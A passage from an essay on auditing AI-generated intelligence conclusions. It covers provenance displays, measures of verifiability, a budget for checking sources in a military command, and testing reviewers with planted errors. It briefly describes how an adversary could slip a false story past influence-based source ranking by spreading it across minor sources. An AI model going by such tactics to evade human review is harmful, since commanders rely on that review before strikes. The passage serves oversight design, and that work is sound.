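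Selecting "one informant" opens the three reports side by side, with the repeated details aligned and the full text available. Another click shows the processing steps, including which model produced the estimate and the software's confidence level that all three reports referred to this building. The processing steps can stay off the first screen because an officer can rarely act on details like a version number. But the display should warn the officer if the model had never been tested on buildings like this one.

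The display works only if someone has established that the allied service was repeating the informant. If nobody knows whether it was, the second line should read "one known origin, one unknown" and the estimate should be a range from 31% to 64%.

A neat screen can give false assurance if the record behind it is wrong. PROV's bundles help by showing who entered each link. It also helps to be careful about what counts as a good record. *From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes four measures:

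- coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources
- soundness, the share of citations that support their claims
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports
- audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

The original, inflated 88% could score well on all four measures. The claim has a complete path to its sources, all three reports mention weapons, there is no conflict to report, and reading them takes a few minutes. None of these measures covers whether the sources are independent, so I would add that as a fifth.

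Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Even "from across the road" might identify the informant, so some officers would have to see a vaguer descriptor. The code numbers suggested earlier are also risky, because someone who saw the same code on forty conclusions could work out where the informant lives or works. The software could match the codes inside a restricted system and show the officer only the number of origins. The officer would still learn that there was one origin, and a cleared analyst could answer further questions.

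### A checking budget

In a hypothetical example, a command produces 200 conclusions a day, each with 8 sources, and checking a source takes 2 minutes. Checking every source would take 200 × 8 × 2 = 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours, which would require nearly seven people working eight-hour shifts. At 5 minutes a source, it would take about 133 hours.

Suppose again that 10 of the 200 conclusions are faulty, each because of one bad source. In 6 of the 10, the bad source is the one that affects the conclusion most. Staff notice 75% of the bad sources they read, roughly the rate at which people caught wrong answers from source text in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

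| Plan | Time per day | Faulty conclusions caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every source | 53 hours 20 minutes | 7.5 |
| Check all sources for 40 random conclusions | 10 hours 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| Check the most influential source for every conclusion | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4.5 |
| Check the most influential source for every conclusion, and all sources for 15 random ones | 10 hours 10 minutes | 4.7 |

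Ranking sources by influence saves nearly 47 hours and catches three times as many faults as the random sample. The ranking doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. The same 6 hours 40 minutes is enough to fully check 25 random conclusions, or one in eight, so ranking catches more faults on average as long as more than one fault in eight lies in the top-ranked source.

However, ranking always misses the same kinds of fault. An enemy who knew the ranking rule could spread a false story across several minor sources. Copies of one report also make each other look unimportant, as they do in removal tests on language models. The software should therefore group sources by origin before ranking them. The reviewer also has to compare at least two sources to detect false corroboration.

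The 15 random checks add little on any one day, but over a month they would catch about 7 of the 120 faults that ranking could not reach. That might be enough to reveal a pattern, such as one program repeatedly matching reports to the wrong street.

Staff can also check each document's age and reliability just once. If the day's 1,600 source entries came from only 500 documents, these checks would take less than 17 hours. Someone would still need to check that a document supported each conclusion that relied on it.

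### Testing with planted errors

The most direct way to test a display is to plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. The test cases should include each fault the display is meant to expose, such as a repeated report, an old image under a new date, or a dropped caveat, as well as plenty of sound conclusions. Researchers then randomly assign reviewers to different displays, give them realistic time limits, and record their decisions and how long they take.

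Reviewers should give a reason for each rejection. A reviewer who rejects the warehouse estimate because the map looks blurred has made the right decision but missed the repeated report, and may approve the next estimate with the same problem.

Tests of a provenance display have to measure detection and false alarms together. If 10 of 200 conclusions are faulty, one display might help staff catch 8 of them but also lead staff to stop 38 sound conclusions. Another might help staff catch 7 and lead them to stop only 10 sound ones. A company checking invoices would probably prefer the second display, but a military command might accept 28 more delays to prevent one more mistaken strike if the delays were short.

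The time people take to check a claim also needs measuring. *From Fluent to Verifiable* suggests counting the steps and sources behind the claim as a quick substitute for timing people. The count is useful for comparing versions of a system, but a one-line caption and a forty-page report each count as one source, even though the report takes longer to check.

These tests need more cases than most studies of displays have used. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, researchers need about 90 faulty cases per display, and more if each reviewer judges several. If only 2% of cases are faulty, as with a fairly reliable system, they need about 4,500 cases per display. Making faults more common reduces the number of cases needed, but it also keeps reviewers unusually alert. One compromise is to run most of the test with frequent faults and a smaller part at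 the realistic rate, to see how much attention drops.

Airport security inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners during ordinary shifts. Doing the same with live strike recommendations would be dangerous, because a reviewer who missed a fake target could cause a missile strike on a real address. Training exercises are safer, and old cases with known mistakes are good material for them, though the Minab school case is probably too well known to use.
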